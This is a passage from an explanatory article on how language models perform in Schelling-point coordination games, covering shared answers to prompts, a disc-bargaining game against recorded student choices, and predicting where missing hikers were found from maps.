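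The best-known example is not necessarily the most common. According to a reader of the post, more than 30 states have a town called Springfield, but Fairview and Midway are more common. Being the capital of Illinois and the setting of *The Simpsons* helps make Springfield better known.

The models did not all agree on some easier prompts, such as those asking for an island, a moon or an AI model. Grok named itself when asked for an AI model. It gave a 36-character identifier when asked for a random-looking string, which another model was very unlikely to match.

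The prompt "A rich man" produced answers such as "A poor man", "If I were a Rich Man" and "nothing". One reader thought the models had misunderstood the task, perhaps because nothing marked where the instructions ended and the prompt began. The author replied that the models' written reasoning showed they understood the game, and that they gave odd answers when they saw no obvious one. Claude's reasoning about the island mentioned looking for a "Schelling point", a term the instructions did not use.

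That reasoning shows that Claude was trying to match, but not that trying made a difference. The test had no human players and no version in which the models picked without trying to match. All the models chose 7, for example, but 7 is also a popular answer among models and people who have nobody to match. Each model answered each prompt only once, so luck may account for the small differences between their scores.

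### Problems without a familiar answer

Nearly all of these questions use familiar words. Models have been trained on a great deal of text about Florida, Saturday night and Springfield, and the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions have been in print since 2010. Success on the questions shows that models can find a shared association in a new list, but it is weaker evidence that they could agree on something nobody has written about.

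The game with the cat and the light bulb is closer to that situation, and Hayler and colleagues attribute the models' failures in such games partly to poor reasoning about their partners. Researchers could test the effect of familiarity directly by asking the same questions with invented places instead of real ones. A sharp drop in agreement would suggest that the models had relied more on learned associations than on a method for finding a focal point.

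Aharon and colleagues included two tasks in which the main clues were positions on a board or map. The first, the Bargaining Table, resembles the games with discs in earlier sections. Two players each have a square on a nine-by-nine board, and each must assign every disc to one player or the other. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value.

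GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the two GPT-oss models, played ten boards against the recorded choices of students. It mostly gave each disc to whichever player was nearer. Together, the model and the students earned about 61 points, compared with 51 when both players were human. Two players who each claimed everything would have lost about 42 points between them.

Model size mainly affected the human partner's score in this game. The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned about 28.5 points, the same as the larger model, but its human partners averaged 18.8 points, compared with 32.0 for the larger model's partners. More reasoning again had little effect. This game is easier to approach without a ready-made answer than a question about prizes, because distance gives both players a clear rule on almost any board.

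The second task used 65 real cases of missing hikers. A model received a map centred on the place where the search began, with features such as trails, roads, streams and lakes, and had to predict where searchers found the person. Schelling's parachutists faced a similar problem, but both were trying to meet. A hiker may be injured or wandering, so a landmark helps with the prediction only if the hiker was drawn to it or followed a route that led there.

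The researchers compared a plain prompt with four that directed the model's attention to human movement and prominent terrain. Over all 65 cases, the best of the four reduced the average error by only 11 metres. Before testing the prompts, the researchers had asked two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to identify the cases where the hiker turned up somewhere that stood out on the map. The gain was larger in those cases.

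| Cases | Number | Average error, plain prompt | Average error, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place stood out, according to GPT-5.5 | 36 | 2,580 m | 2,410 m |
| Place stood out, according to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 3,086 m | 2,882 m |

The improvement is about 7 per cent in both rows, but the prediction is still more than two kilometres from the hiker. The evidence for the improvement is moderate, since this was the best of four prompts and the second row has only 19 cases. In the remaining cases, the special prompts usually increased the error by drawing the model towards landmarks that the hiker had not reached.

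The two models disagreed about which places stood out, and GPT-5.5 accepted almost twice as many as Gemini. They also worked from maps that showed where the hiker had been found, so a search team still looking for the hiker could not use their judgements to decide when to trust a landmark.
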